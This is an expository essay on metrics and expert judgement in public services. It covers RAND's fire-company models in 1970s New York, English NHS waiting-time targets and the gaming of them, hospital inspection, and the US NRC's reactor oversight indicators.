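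Kolesar had spent days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and fires, and wondered aloud why there was no simple law for how many companies a city needed. Edward Blum, the project's leader, immediately answered that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies. If companies divide an area evenly and each one's patch becomes four times as large, the patch's sides double, so the average trip doubles too. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked the relation against theory, simulated data and measurements. Under this relation, the average distance is proportional to √(*A*/*m*), where *A* is the area and *m* is the number of companies free to respond.

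Suppose the city cuts an area from 16 companies to 12. The effect depends on how many are usually busy.

| Companies always busy | Free before | Free after | Increase in average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12 | 15% |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 22% |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 41% |

Travel time increases by a smaller percentage than distance, because a fire engine spends most of a short trip speeding up and slowing down. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner (1975), in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, found that a short trip of distance *D* takes 2√(*D*/*a*), where *a* is the acceleration, and a longer trip takes *v*/*a* + *D*/*v*, where *v* is the cruising speed. A 22% increase in distance therefore adds about 11% to the time of a short trip, and closer to 22% to that of a very long one.

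The square-root relationship is also a reason to close companies where there are many of them. Suppose two districts are the same size, but one has 16 free companies and the other has 4. Closing one company adds about 3% to the average distance in the first district and 15% in the second, where trips were already twice as long. Closing one in the first district therefore adds less to the total distance travelled, unless that district has more than about nine times as many alarms. If the aim is to equalise average travel times, the number of alarms matters mainly because alarms keep companies busy.

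Someone therefore had to choose between the shortest average trip for the city and similar trips for every neighbourhood. One of the project's models, by Kenneth Rider, let a fire chief adjust the balance between the two. The modellers also sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes, such as high-rise offices, dense housing with a high risk of fire, and low wooden houses. If companies could reach an area faster than other areas in its class, it became a candidate for closures.

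### Six companies closed, seven moved

In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. It also introduced adaptive response in the areas with the most fires. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) put the savings at more than $5 million a year, on an operating budget of about $375 million. It also reported that the changes had reduced the companies' workload and spread the companies more fairly across the city.

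By 1974 New York was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. Analysts used the models to look for closures that would do the least harm. From 1975 they had a more detailed tool, which RAND's *Firehouse Site Evaluation Model* (1974) introduces to city officials. The tool estimated the travel time to every alarm box on a map, so analysts could compare times before and after a proposed closure. By 1978, Green and Kolesar write, the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies.

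### The Wallaces, Flood and the modellers' reply

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who studied the spread of disease in cities, obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and have attacked them ever since. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their 1998 book, they call the work "pseudoscience". They mainly object that RAND judged fire protection by average response times and the availability of companies rather than by deaths, injuries and damage. They also claim that the closures set off an epidemic of fires.

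The two sides argued in the journal *Management Science* in 1980. The federal housing department, HUD, had paid to spread the models to other cities, and one of the modellers had published an article about that effort. The Wallaces questioned the modellers' competence and professional responsibility in *Rand-HUD Fire Models*. Jan Chaiken, Edward Ignall, Kolesar and Warren Walker replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces had been repeating these allegations for more than three years, and that the modeller's article barely mentioned New York.

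The journalist Joe Flood later brought the story to a wider public in *The Fires* (2011), which focuses on two mayors, RAND and an ambitious O'Hagan, who became fire commissioner in 1973. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still presents the fire project as a success and asks what other modellers can learn from it.

### Was the model wrong?

The model did allow for busy companies. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* gives the expected travel time as *α* + *β*[*A*/(*n* − *λS*)]^*γ*, where *n* is the number of engines stationed in the area, *λ* is the number of alarms an hour and *S* is the total engine time an average alarm takes up. With two alarms an hour and two engine-hours for each, four engines are busy on average, and the formula subtracts them from *n*. The Wallaces' own description of RAND's method includes this subtraction.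 Their better objection is to the inputs, because they say RAND assumed two engines went to each alarm when the standard was still three, which would make companies look more available than they were.

Flood also overstates RAND's finding on traffic. He wrote that RAND had found traffic to play no role in response times, but Kolesar, Walker and Hausner found that traffic and the time of day had minor effects on average speed. Wolfe quotes a fuller report in which the worst reduction in speed was about 20%, between eight and nine in the morning. That was less than the department had expected, but it still makes a journey about a quarter longer.

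These findings rested on limited measurements. The Wallaces report that RAND timed 2,000 trips by 15 units, of which 11 were in Lower Manhattan and none in the Bronx. The sample included no engines. Wolfe replies that engines lacked sufficiently precise odometers and that the researchers did not want to burden the busiest companies. Those reasons are understandable, but the researchers took no measurements on the streets at the centre of the dispute.

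Some crews threw the stopwatches against firehouse walls. Evanometrica's *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts*, a review of Flood's book by a graduate of RAND's school, adds that other crews distorted their times. Some hoped slow times would bring them more resources, and others feared being punished for slow times. Green and Kolesar report that later work in other cities supported the general formula. MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus* notes that ISO, which rates fire protection for insurers, still uses RAND's equation. The formula's shape is therefore probably sound, but the figures for particular New York neighbourhoods are less certain.

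The square-root formula also understates the average distance when it uses the average number of free companies. If eight companies are free half the time and four the other half, using the average of six gives a distance about 4% too low. That error is small, but the average also hides the nights when nearly every company is out, which is when a closure matters most. Average response times hide variation too. In Thomson's figures for 2002 to 2010, companies took an average of 4 minutes 1 second to reach serious fires, but they took more than four minutes to reach about 46% of them.

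A popular claim is that the model ignored the river between Harlem and the South Bronx. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* repeats it without a source. The published formula for a region has no term for rivers, and the Wallaces say that RAND measured distances in straight lines, so such an error was possible. It would have affected the results only if an analyst had treated the two banks as one region or counted Harlem's companies as cover for the Bronx. The Wallaces list many faults in the models, but not this one. The same web page says that RAND recommended closing 13 companies across the Bronx, but that was the number closed or moved in the whole city in November 1972. This apparent mistake is a reason to doubt the page's claim about the river.

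Using response time as the measure was a more serious weakness. In 1972 or 1973 Ignall wrote a memo to his colleagues asking, in effect, how much a minute of response time mattered. He proposed comparing property damage with the distance companies had travelled, and listed the difficulties, such as the lack of good records of how large a fire was when the first company arrived. The memo reads more like an ordinary research proposal than proof that RAND knew its work was unethical, which is how the Wallaces treat it. But it does confirm that the department was closing companies before anyone had measured how much harm a delay would do.

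RAND timed crews only until they reached the alarm box, and they might need another two to ten minutes to get water on the fire. Firefighters knew that this took longer in a crowded tenement than in a one-family house. An extra minute of travel could also matter more in a tenement, because fire spreads faster there and threatens more people. The hazard classes accounted for some of this difference, but very coarsely.

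### Was it used as its authors advised?

RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) recommends its model for the first steps of a study but warns that it cannot assess specific locations in detail. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says that the recent changes in New York were "based partially" on its analysis. The Wallaces insist that a travel-time model was the sole basis for the closures of 1972 and 1974.

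Fire officers seem to have had more say than that. An article by Flood, excerpted in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, describes how the department drew up one list of closures from the number of runs and predicted response times, and sent it to senior chiefs and borough commanders. They removed companies near a large hospital or gas tanks, or with good highway access, and less important companies took their place on the list. This was a sensible use of expert judgement, because the travel-time formula included none of those facts.

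Flood also accuses O'Hagan of manipulating the results to protect politically powerful neighbourhoods. One aide recalled that O'Hagan would have a model run again if he disliked the result. Wolfe responds that anyone using a simulation runs it repeatedly. That is true, but O'Hagan could still have chosen the run that suited him. She also cites a company in Queens that closed in 1972 despite an assemblyman's protest. Neither account is conclusive, because Wolfe is plainly loyal to O'Hagan and Flood relies heavily on anonymous recollections. Green and Kolesar concede that some of the considerations behind the closures were "overtly political".

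Poor neighbourhoods could have lost companies even if nobody had interfered. The department had placed companies most densely where fires were most common, so response times there were short, and a rule that closes companies where response times are short will close them in those same places. Decades later, Thomson found the same pattern in 26 companies that the city closed in 2003 or proposed to close in 2011, of which 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

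Officers in the Bronx had argued for another approach. In 1970 Charles Kirby, a Bronx chief, reported that the borough's new companies would handle much of the expected rise in fires. He thought they would give the city time to deal with poor housing and uncollected rubbish, and he wanted a senior fire officer to work with the housing agencies. The analysts proposed having more companies on duty in the evening, when alarms peaked, but the firefighters' union defeated every version of the plan.

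The union and residents also challenged the closures in court as racially motivated. Green and Kolesar credit the analysis with helping to defeat the lawsuits. In the two main federal cases, however, judges refused to halt the closures while the cases continued, and the plaintiffs later dropped both. No court decided whether the closures were racially motivated.

### Did the closures cause the fires?

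Alarms had almost doubled by 1968, four years before the first closures made using the models. The Wallaces themselves date the contagious spread of fires to that year, when the department was still adding companies. So the closures cannot have started the rise, though they may have made it worse. If a company arrives late, a small fire can destroy a building. Residents and landlords may then abandon the block, leaving empty buildings that burn more easily.

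The department's annual reports, which Wolfe reproduces, are consistent with several explanations. Building fires rose by 28% in the Bronx between 1969 and 1976, and by 17% in the rest of the city, but by 1978 the Bronx had fewer than in 1969. The Bronx also lost nearly 303,000 residents during the 1970s, so there were fewer people to start fires and fewer homes to burn. The share of fires set deliberately is also uncertain. Investigators confirmed about 3,600 to 4,600 cases of arson a year between 1972 and 1977, but a fire chief estimated in 1977 that arson actually caused between 25% and 40% of all building fires.

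Flood points to Engine 46 in the Bronx, which answered 40% more fires in the year it lost its partner company. Some of that increase must have been fires the partner would have answered. *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (1983) examines the fires in Bushwick, Brooklyn, from 1976 to 1978, and finds that they came and went in patches, like an infestation of parasites. It assumes that the cuts "are known to have initiated" the epidemic, but the way the fires spread cannot establish what started the epidemic.

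The modellers' defence has a similar gap. According to Wolfe, they replied in 1980 that civilian deaths per thousand building fires had fallen from 6.1 in 1958–71 to 5.4 in 1972–78. But if closures let more fires spread between buildings, both fires and deaths would have increased, and the ratio could have fallen even as more people died. The yearly totals are a little more reassuring, since deaths peaked at 310 in 1970 and were 289 in 1976, but the city's population was also shrinking.

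A better test would compare fires in neighbourhoods that lost a company with fires in similar neighbourhoods that kept theirs, before and after each closure. It would also have to separate the effect of the closures from the effect of smaller crews. During the fiscal crisis the department lost 19% of its workforce but only 7% of its companies, and in 1975 it reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. The travel-time formula has no term for crew size, so it treated an engine with four firefighters as equivalent to one with five.

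## English hospitals: targets, star ratings and inspectors

From 2001 the English government used numerical targets to judge hospital managers, who could lose their jobs if they missed one. Long waits for treatment fell sharply, but some hospitals and ambulance services falsified their figures. In 2013 England began to rely more on expert judgement again, sending large teams of inspectors into every hospital. Researchers could then test whether hospital statistics predicted the inspectors' conclusions.

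### Who decided how long patients waited

The National Health Service (NHS) pays for treatment from taxes and provides most of it free. A patient who needs a routine operation, such as a new hip, sees a family doctor, then a hospital specialist, and then waits for admission. Specialists used to have wide freedom to decide who went first. A surgeon could move a patient up the list because her condition was getting worse, but nobody had to justify passing over the others. In the early 1990s some people waited more than two years. In *This time, the doctors didn't know best*, the journalist Laurance accuses doctors of putting routine cases behind more interesting ones as well as more urgent ones, and patients at the back of the queue could not tell which reason applied to them.

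In 2000 Tony Blair's Labour government promised to cut the maximum wait for admission to 18 months in March 2001, then to 15, 12 and 9 months in the next three years, and to 6 months by the end of 2005. Surgeons still chose the order in which they treated patients, so the target limited their judgement without replacing it.

The government enforced this target and others through star ratings. From 2001 it published an annual rating for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other services, such as ambulances. The rating, from zero to three stars, combined about 50 measures and gave extra weight to a few "key targets" such as waiting times. Managers of trusts that did badly risked dismissal, while trusts that did well gained more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call this regime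 "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. According to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, Gwyn Bevan was on secondment from 2000 to 2003 to the Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate that came to publish the ratings.

### Shorter waits than in Scotland

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Hospitals also received more money over these years, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the targets worked.

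Scotland offers a comparison because it shared England's health policy until 1999, when the United Kingdom gave its smaller nations control of their own health services. Scotland kept a looser guarantee of 12 months and did not threaten managers' jobs. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) measured how much waiting times changed in England after 2000 and subtracted the change in Scotland, to remove the effect of anything that altered waits equally in both countries.

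The researchers first had to account for the patients Scotland left out of its published figures: those who had postponed treatment, those whom doctors considered a low priority, and some others. In December 2002 these patients made up 28% of the 109,000 people waiting. By early 2004 the published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than nine months, but the share was over 10% when the excluded patients were counted.

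The English regime reduced long waits whichever figures the researchers used. The share of patients on waiting lists who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more than in Scotland. On the more cautious estimates, this was a fall of about 20% from the 1997 level. The equivalent falls were about 35% for waits over nine months and 60% for waits over a year. The effects shrank but did not disappear when Propper and colleagues allowed for spending and staffing.

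A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for hidden harms of the targets. Relative to Scotland, the average wait of treated patients fell by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile fell by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals had not shortened waits by treating fewer people. The researchers found no effect on the number of emergency admissions or on how long planned patients stayed. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and the death rate after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points.

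The fall in deaths is weak evidence that the targets worked, because England was also running a separate programme to improve heart care. The study makes it unlikely that hospitals shortened waits by giving patients much more dangerous treatment. It cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of publishing the results or threatening to sack managers, because England introduced all three together.

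### Eight minutes

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the eight-minute target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst reached nearly 70%. If crews record times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but in some services it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped immediately after. The inspectorate found that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to under eight minutes.

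The services could also influence which calls counted. The share of calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and they could differ on when the clock started. Some reportedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, where one ambulance could reach more people in time. Rural patients would then wait longer, even if the recorded response times were accurate.

Bevan and Hood report similar tactics in hospitals. Some brought in extra A&E staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could treat them within four hours of letting them in. Others met a target for moving emergency patients from trolleys to beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96% of A&E patients leaving within four hours, but only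 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had.

At one major hospital, the eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Nobody knows how common gaming was, because no official body routinely audited the figures. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking an "audit hole" and suspect that ministers preferred not to look for gaming.

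Even so, waits for operations probably did get shorter. Hospitals could make their lists look better by suspending or removing patients, and Propper and colleagues found some evidence that they did. But the researchers' main figures come from the records of patients who were admitted to hospital, and count the whole time from the decision to admit them. Suspending a patient would not shorten that time, although the records leave out patients who left the list without treatment. The evidence of gaming casts more doubt on the ambulance and A&E figures, which relied on times that the staff themselves recorded.

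### Two tasks and one reward

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of why rewards can improve the work an employer measures and damage the rest. An employee divides her effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder to work on another, a stronger reward for the measured task will draw effort away from the unmeasured one.

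Suppose a hospital manager puts effort *a* into shortening waits, which the ministry measures, and effort *b* into good nursing, which it does not. She cares equally about both, and the ministry adds a reward of strength *s* for shorter waits. She chooses *a* and *b* to make this expression as large as possible:

(6 + *s*)*a* + 6*b* − ½*a*² − ½*b*² − ½*ab*

The first two terms are what she gains from her work. The squared terms make each task harder the more of it she does, and the last term makes each task harder the more she does of the other. Her best choice is *a* = 4 + 4*s*/3 and *b* = 4 − 2*s*/3, until *b* reaches zero. The last column of the table assumes that patients benefit in proportion to *a* × *b*, since a prompt operation does patients little good if they are neglected on the ward.

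| Reward (*s*) | Effort on waits (*a*) | Effort on nursing (*b*) | Benefit to patients (*a* × *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a mild reward helps patients. A reward of 3 leaves them no better off than no reward would, even though the manager works harder, and a reward of 6 leaves them much worse off. The ministry has figures only for waits, which improve with each row of the table. An employer who cares about unmeasured work may therefore do better with weak rewards, or none.

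The damage comes entirely from the term ½*ab*. Without it, effort on nursing would stay at 6 however strong the reward. If work on one task made the other easier, as better management of beds might, nursing would improve along with waits. Whether a target does harm therefore depends on how far the two kinds of work compete. In the eye department they competed directly, because each appointment given to a new patient left one fewer for existing patients. For planned surgery as a whole, the comparison with Scotland suggests that they competed much less. But that study measured other care by admissions, length of stay and deaths, and a hospital could neglect frail patients in many ways without changing any of these.

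### Stafford Hospital

Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, became the best-known case of such neglect. In the second half of the 2000s, some patients went without help to eat, drink or reach a toilet, and some lay in soiled sheets. The barrister Robert Francis led a public inquiry that reported in 2013. He mainly blamed the trust's board, which had not listened to patients and staff. The board had given acceptable care a lower priority than waiting targets, its finances and its application for "foundation" status, which brought more independence.

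This resembles the bottom of the table, but the targets were not the only cause. The trust was also cutting staff to save money, which left less total effort for patients. Other English hospitals faced the same targets, and most did not fail this badly.

A different set of numbers helped to expose the neglect. From 2007 a group at Imperial College London used routine hospital records to look for unusually high death rates across 122 diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, by the group that runs the system, explains that the system keeps a running total for each trust, known as a cumulative sum chart. Each death raises the total and each survival lowers it, by amounts that depend on how ill the patient was.

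If the chart tests whether the odds of death have doubled, a patient with a 10% risk of dying adds about 0.60 to the total if he dies and subtracts about 0.10 if he survives, though the total never falls below zero. In a normal hospital, the many small subtractions outweigh the occasional additions. If deaths become too frequent, the total rises until it crosses a limit, and the group sends the trust a letter.

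The group describes its alerts as "critical in triggering the initial investigation" at Stafford. It has an interest in saying so, and patients' relatives were also campaigning. The trust's managers first suggested that clerks had recorded illnesses wrongly, which was possible, because such errors can make patients seem less ill than they were. The Healthcare Commission, then the inspectorate, settled the matter by sending people to the hospital to talk to staff, patients and families. It had learned where to look from the mortality figures, but could not learn from them what was happening on the wards. Bevan and Hood borrow the phrase "tin openers rather than dials" for indicators like this.

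Goodhart's law can apply to alarms of this kind too. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths in general practice, applied afterwards to the records, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known the threshold, because he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion.

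### Checking the paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power had already questioned whether more checking would help. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he argued that auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and that what auditors examined had changed as it spread. Auditors seldom have the time or skill to judge a nurse's work. They can more easily check whether the hospital has a nursing policy, whether a committee reviews it and whether someone signed the forms. Hospitals learn to produce these records, and the audit reassures the public while revealing little about the care. Power called such exercises "rituals of verification".

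Under the system that replaced the star ratings, trusts declared each year whether they met national standards. The inspectorate compared the declarations with other data and visited only some of the trusts. Bevan and Hood warned in 2006 that this shift towards self-assessment would make gaming harder to discover. An honest declaration could also be wrong if the board did not know what was happening on its wards.

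Power's claim is hard to test, because people can disagree about which checks are mere ritual. It also explains only part of what went wrong with the targets. The NHS had many overseers, but none regularly checked whether the waiting-time figures were true. The spot checks at 41 trusts showed that more auditing would have been useful. Bevan and Hood recommended auditing the data, keeping some details of the assessment secret in advance and visiting hospitals at random.

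### The statistics against the inspectors

Expert scrutiny had also failed. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery, and a public inquiry partly blamed a "club culture" for the delay in noticing the problem. *Accounting for failure*, a study of health regulation, notes that trust managers later questioned the qualifications of visiting reviewers. One informant described a "Queen Mother approach", in which hospitals gave inspectors a lavish welcome and sent staff who were "a bit smelly" home for the day.

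The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which became the regulator in 2009, redesigned its inspections after Stafford. From 2013 it sent large teams of doctors, nurses, managers and patient representatives. They asked whether services were safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, and rated them "Outstanding", "Good", "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate".

The CQC also used a statistical tool, Intelligent Monitoring, to help decide which hospitals to inspect first. It scored each trust on about 150 indicators, from death rates to the share of staff vaccinated against flu. An indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk, and the tool divided the total by the worst possible score. For example, a trust with five risks and one elevated risk on 100 indicators scored 7 out of 200, or 3.5%. A score of 7% or more put a trust in the highest of six risk bands.

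In *Intelligent Monitoring?* (2016), Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections. They counted the top three bands as high risk and the two lower ratings as poor performance.

| Score before the inspection | Inspectors rated the trust well | Inspectors rated the trust poorly |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 |

The tool was right in 49 cases, or 47.6%. Predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been right in 82 cases, or 80%. Trusts the tool classed as low risk were slightly more likely to get a poor rating (81%) than those it classed as high risk (78%). It did a little better at identifying the very worst trusts. Of the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band, 22% were rated "Inadequate", against 9% of the others, but seven of the thirteen "Inadequate" trusts were outside that band.

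One possible explanation is that the tool gave every indicator the same weight. Equal weights did little harm in Burgess's parole tables, however, and a later study let the weights vary without success. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, fitted a formula with 57 indicators to the first half of the trusts inspected. It reproduced all their ratings, but was right only 24% of the time for the other half, about what chance would produce. The formula had 57 adjustable weights and only about 60 trusts to fit, so it had probably picked up mostly chance patterns.

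The data may have been too coarse. Most indicators described a whole trust, which might have one dangerous ward among many good ones. Sorting the results into three scores also lost detail. On the safety indicators, 94% of the scores were "no evidence of risk", although inspectors most often rated trusts "Requires improvement" for safety.

Formulas usually matched or beat the experts in parole and bail, where researchers could check both against what people later did. The hospital studies checked the indicators against the inspectors' ratings, so a poor match could mean that the indicators were wrong, the inspectors were wrong, or the two were assessing different things. Inspectors also received statistics before their visits, which if anything should have brought their ratings closer to the indicators. These studies are good evidence against using the tool to decide which hospitals to skip,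 but they do not establish that the inspectors measured care correctly.

### What patients wrote

Patients' comments predicted the ratings better. In *Wisdom of patients*, Griffiths and Leaver (2017) collected reviews from an NHS website and Facebook, and posts from Twitter. Software picked out only about 21,000 of the 1.3 million Twitter posts as original comments on the quality of care. The researchers turned each comment into a score from one to five stars and averaged the scores for the 90 days before each of 456 inspections.

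Hospitals with better comments tended to get better ratings. If the CQC had inspected only the 80 hospitals with the lowest scores, it would have given 70 of them (87.5%) one of the two poorer ratings, compared with about 72% of hospitals chosen at random. None of the 80 was "Outstanding". But the list would have missed 16 of the 30 "Inadequate" hospitals, so comments could help to set priorities but would not be a safe basis for skipping an inspection. Comments might also become less informative once hospitals knew that they affected inspections, because staff could easily ask satisfied patients to post reviews.

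### Whether inspectors agreed

*Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which 286 inspectors rated ten short extracts from inspection reports and decided which of the five questions, such as safety or leadership, each extract mainly concerned. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement on ratings was about 0.79 for individual inspectors and 0.85 for simulated groups of five deciding by majority vote. Agreement on the choice of question was lower, at 0.34 for individuals and 0.55 for groups.

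Agreement varied from extract to extract. For one, 93% of inspectors chose "Good", while for another, 51% chose "Requires improvement" and 48% "Good". The interviews help to explain such splits. One team was discussing a department with three "never events" (serious mistakes that should never happen) in six months. One member asked how anyone could call it good, while another thought the steps it had taken to prevent a fourth were the best he had seen. Both reasons were relevant, and the rating scale had no rule for weighing one against the other.

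Inspectors may well agree less on real inspections than they did in the study, where they all read the same sentences. On a ward, two inspectors may notice different things or speak to different patients. Discussion may bring a team closer to agreement, but it could also let a confident senior doctor persuade the rest. Inspectors who agree may still all be making the same mistake.

### League tables and the reform of inspection

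The waiting-time targets tightened until 2008, when the maximum became 18 weeks, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) later found that the NHS was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets. It argued for having fewer targets and basing them on how much care the service can provide. Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, agrees that targets can work but warns that badly designed ones could do more harm than good.

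The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to meet the 18-week standard again by 2029. Health Policy Insight, a commentary site, saw signs that "targets and terror" was returning. In September 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service, began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts. They combine measures such as waiting times, safety and finances into a score that places each trust in one of four groups. Ministers offered the best trusts more freedom and said that managers of failing ones could lose pay. A trust in deficit cannot enter the top two groups, however good its care. That rule gives boards a strong reason to balance their books, which was also a priority of the Stafford board.

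Inspection, by contrast, is moving back towards expert judgement. In late 2023 the CQC introduced a framework in which inspectors scored separate pieces of evidence and a formula combined the scores into a rating. The following year a government review by Penny Dash, a doctor and NHS chair, found that the CQC was doing well under half as many inspections as before the pandemic and had lost much of its specialist expertise. In October 2025 the CQC proposed to drop the detailed scoring. Inspectors would again rate a service directly on each of the five questions, using written descriptions of what each rating means for that kind of service.

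## American nuclear plants: performance indicators beside resident inspectors

In 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, replaced its expert grades with a system of indicators and risk scores. England's hospital regulator made the opposite change in 2013. The NRC kept its inspectors, including at least two "resident" inspectors who work full-time at each plant, but the new system changed how inspectors could use their opinions. Since 2025, the NRC has used improving figures to justify cutting inspection hours by more than a third.

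### Report cards

The NRC was already grading plants before 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The lowest grade was a C, which meant acceptable. Three Mile Island had been getting B's, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every year or two, officials reviewed what inspectors had recorded about a plant and rated it in four to seven broad areas. No rule fixed how much any event should count. Plant owners complained that the ratings were subjective, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* largely agrees. Officials had so much material that they could pick a few examples to support what they already believed, and an owner could dismiss a criticism because the evidence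 was almost two years old. The group usually wants stricter regulation, so its agreement with the industry makes the complaint somewhat more credible.

The NRC suspended SALP in late 1998 and tested a replacement at nine sites. According to the NRC report on the trial, one aim was that subjective judgements should not be "central features" of oversight. The commissioners approved the replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, for use from 2 April 2000. The Initial Implementation Evaluation Panel (2001) found it more objective and predictable than SALP. For its *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics*, the NRC asked outsiders whether the process was objective, and only the industry answered, saying that it was.

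### From a fault to a response

The process divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could destabilize it, keeping emergency systems ready, maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material, and preparing for emergencies. The other three are radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and physical security.

Two kinds of evidence feed into the cornerstones. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, and each indicator is green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. Inspectors carry out standard "baseline" inspections at every plant, concentrating on areas the indicators don't cover. As of 2000, these inspections took about 2,165 hours a year at each site.

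When inspectors find that an operator has fallen short, they decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, they use a procedure called significance determination to give it one of the same four colours. The Action Matrix, a table of responses, then combines the colours from inspections and indicators. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) describes the criteria that applied until 2026. A "performance area" means reactor safety, radiation safety or security.

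| Column | What put a plant there | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green results only | Baseline inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites in a performance area | An extra inspection of the causes |
| 3 | Three whites or one yellow in a performance area | A larger inspection, which also looked at safety culture |
| 4 | Several yellows, or one red | A much broader inspection and a review by senior managers |

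A fifth column is for plants that the NRC considers too unsafe to run. The matrix is close to a mechanical rule, though the NRC can formally deviate from the listed response. Most of the remaining judgement lies in deciding what counts as a problem and what colour to assign it.

### Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor. Scrams are sensible to count because each one puts some strain on equipment and staff, and it is usually obvious whether one has happened. The rules for this indicator and the others are in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote jointly with the NRC.

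Operators add up the unplanned scrams over the last four quarters, multiply by 7,000, and divide by the number of hours the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction). Seven thousand hours is about 80% of a year. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25.

| Critical hours | Unplanned scrams | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3 | 2.6 | Green |
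| 8,000 | 4 | 3.5 | White |
| 4,000 | 2 | 3.5 | White |
| 8,000 | 7 | 6.1 | Yellow |
| 8,000 | 29 | 25.4 | Red |

A plant that spent half the year shut for repairs can turn white after two scrams, while one that ran all year would turn white only after four. To reach the red threshold, a plant would have to scram more than once a fortnight. The NRC set the white threshold to identify plants that performed unusually badly by the standards of the 1990s, but based the yellow and red thresholds on estimates of the risk of core damage. A scram seldom leads to such damage, so it takes a great many to add much risk.

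Even this simple count leads to disputes. *Archived FAQs* (2007), a collection of rulings on the indicators, records one from the New Jersey company PSEG. A dropped control rod had stopped the chain reaction, and the operators then tripped the reactor to insert the other rods. PSEG argued that the trip should not count because the reactor was no longer critical.

The scram count includes shutdowns that operators start by hand. An operator who shuts a reactor down as a precaution may therefore make the figure worse, and one whose plant already has three scrams has a small reason to wait. Gaming, a danger familiar from English hospitals, could here affect decisions in the control room as well as records.

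### How a fault gets its colour

For most faults in reactor equipment, the colour of a finding depends on probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could damage the core and multiply the probabilities of the steps in each sequence. They estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of more than one in a million makes a finding white, more than one in 100,000 makes it yellow, and more than one in 10,000 makes it red. Security and emergency planning mostly use other criteria, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack.

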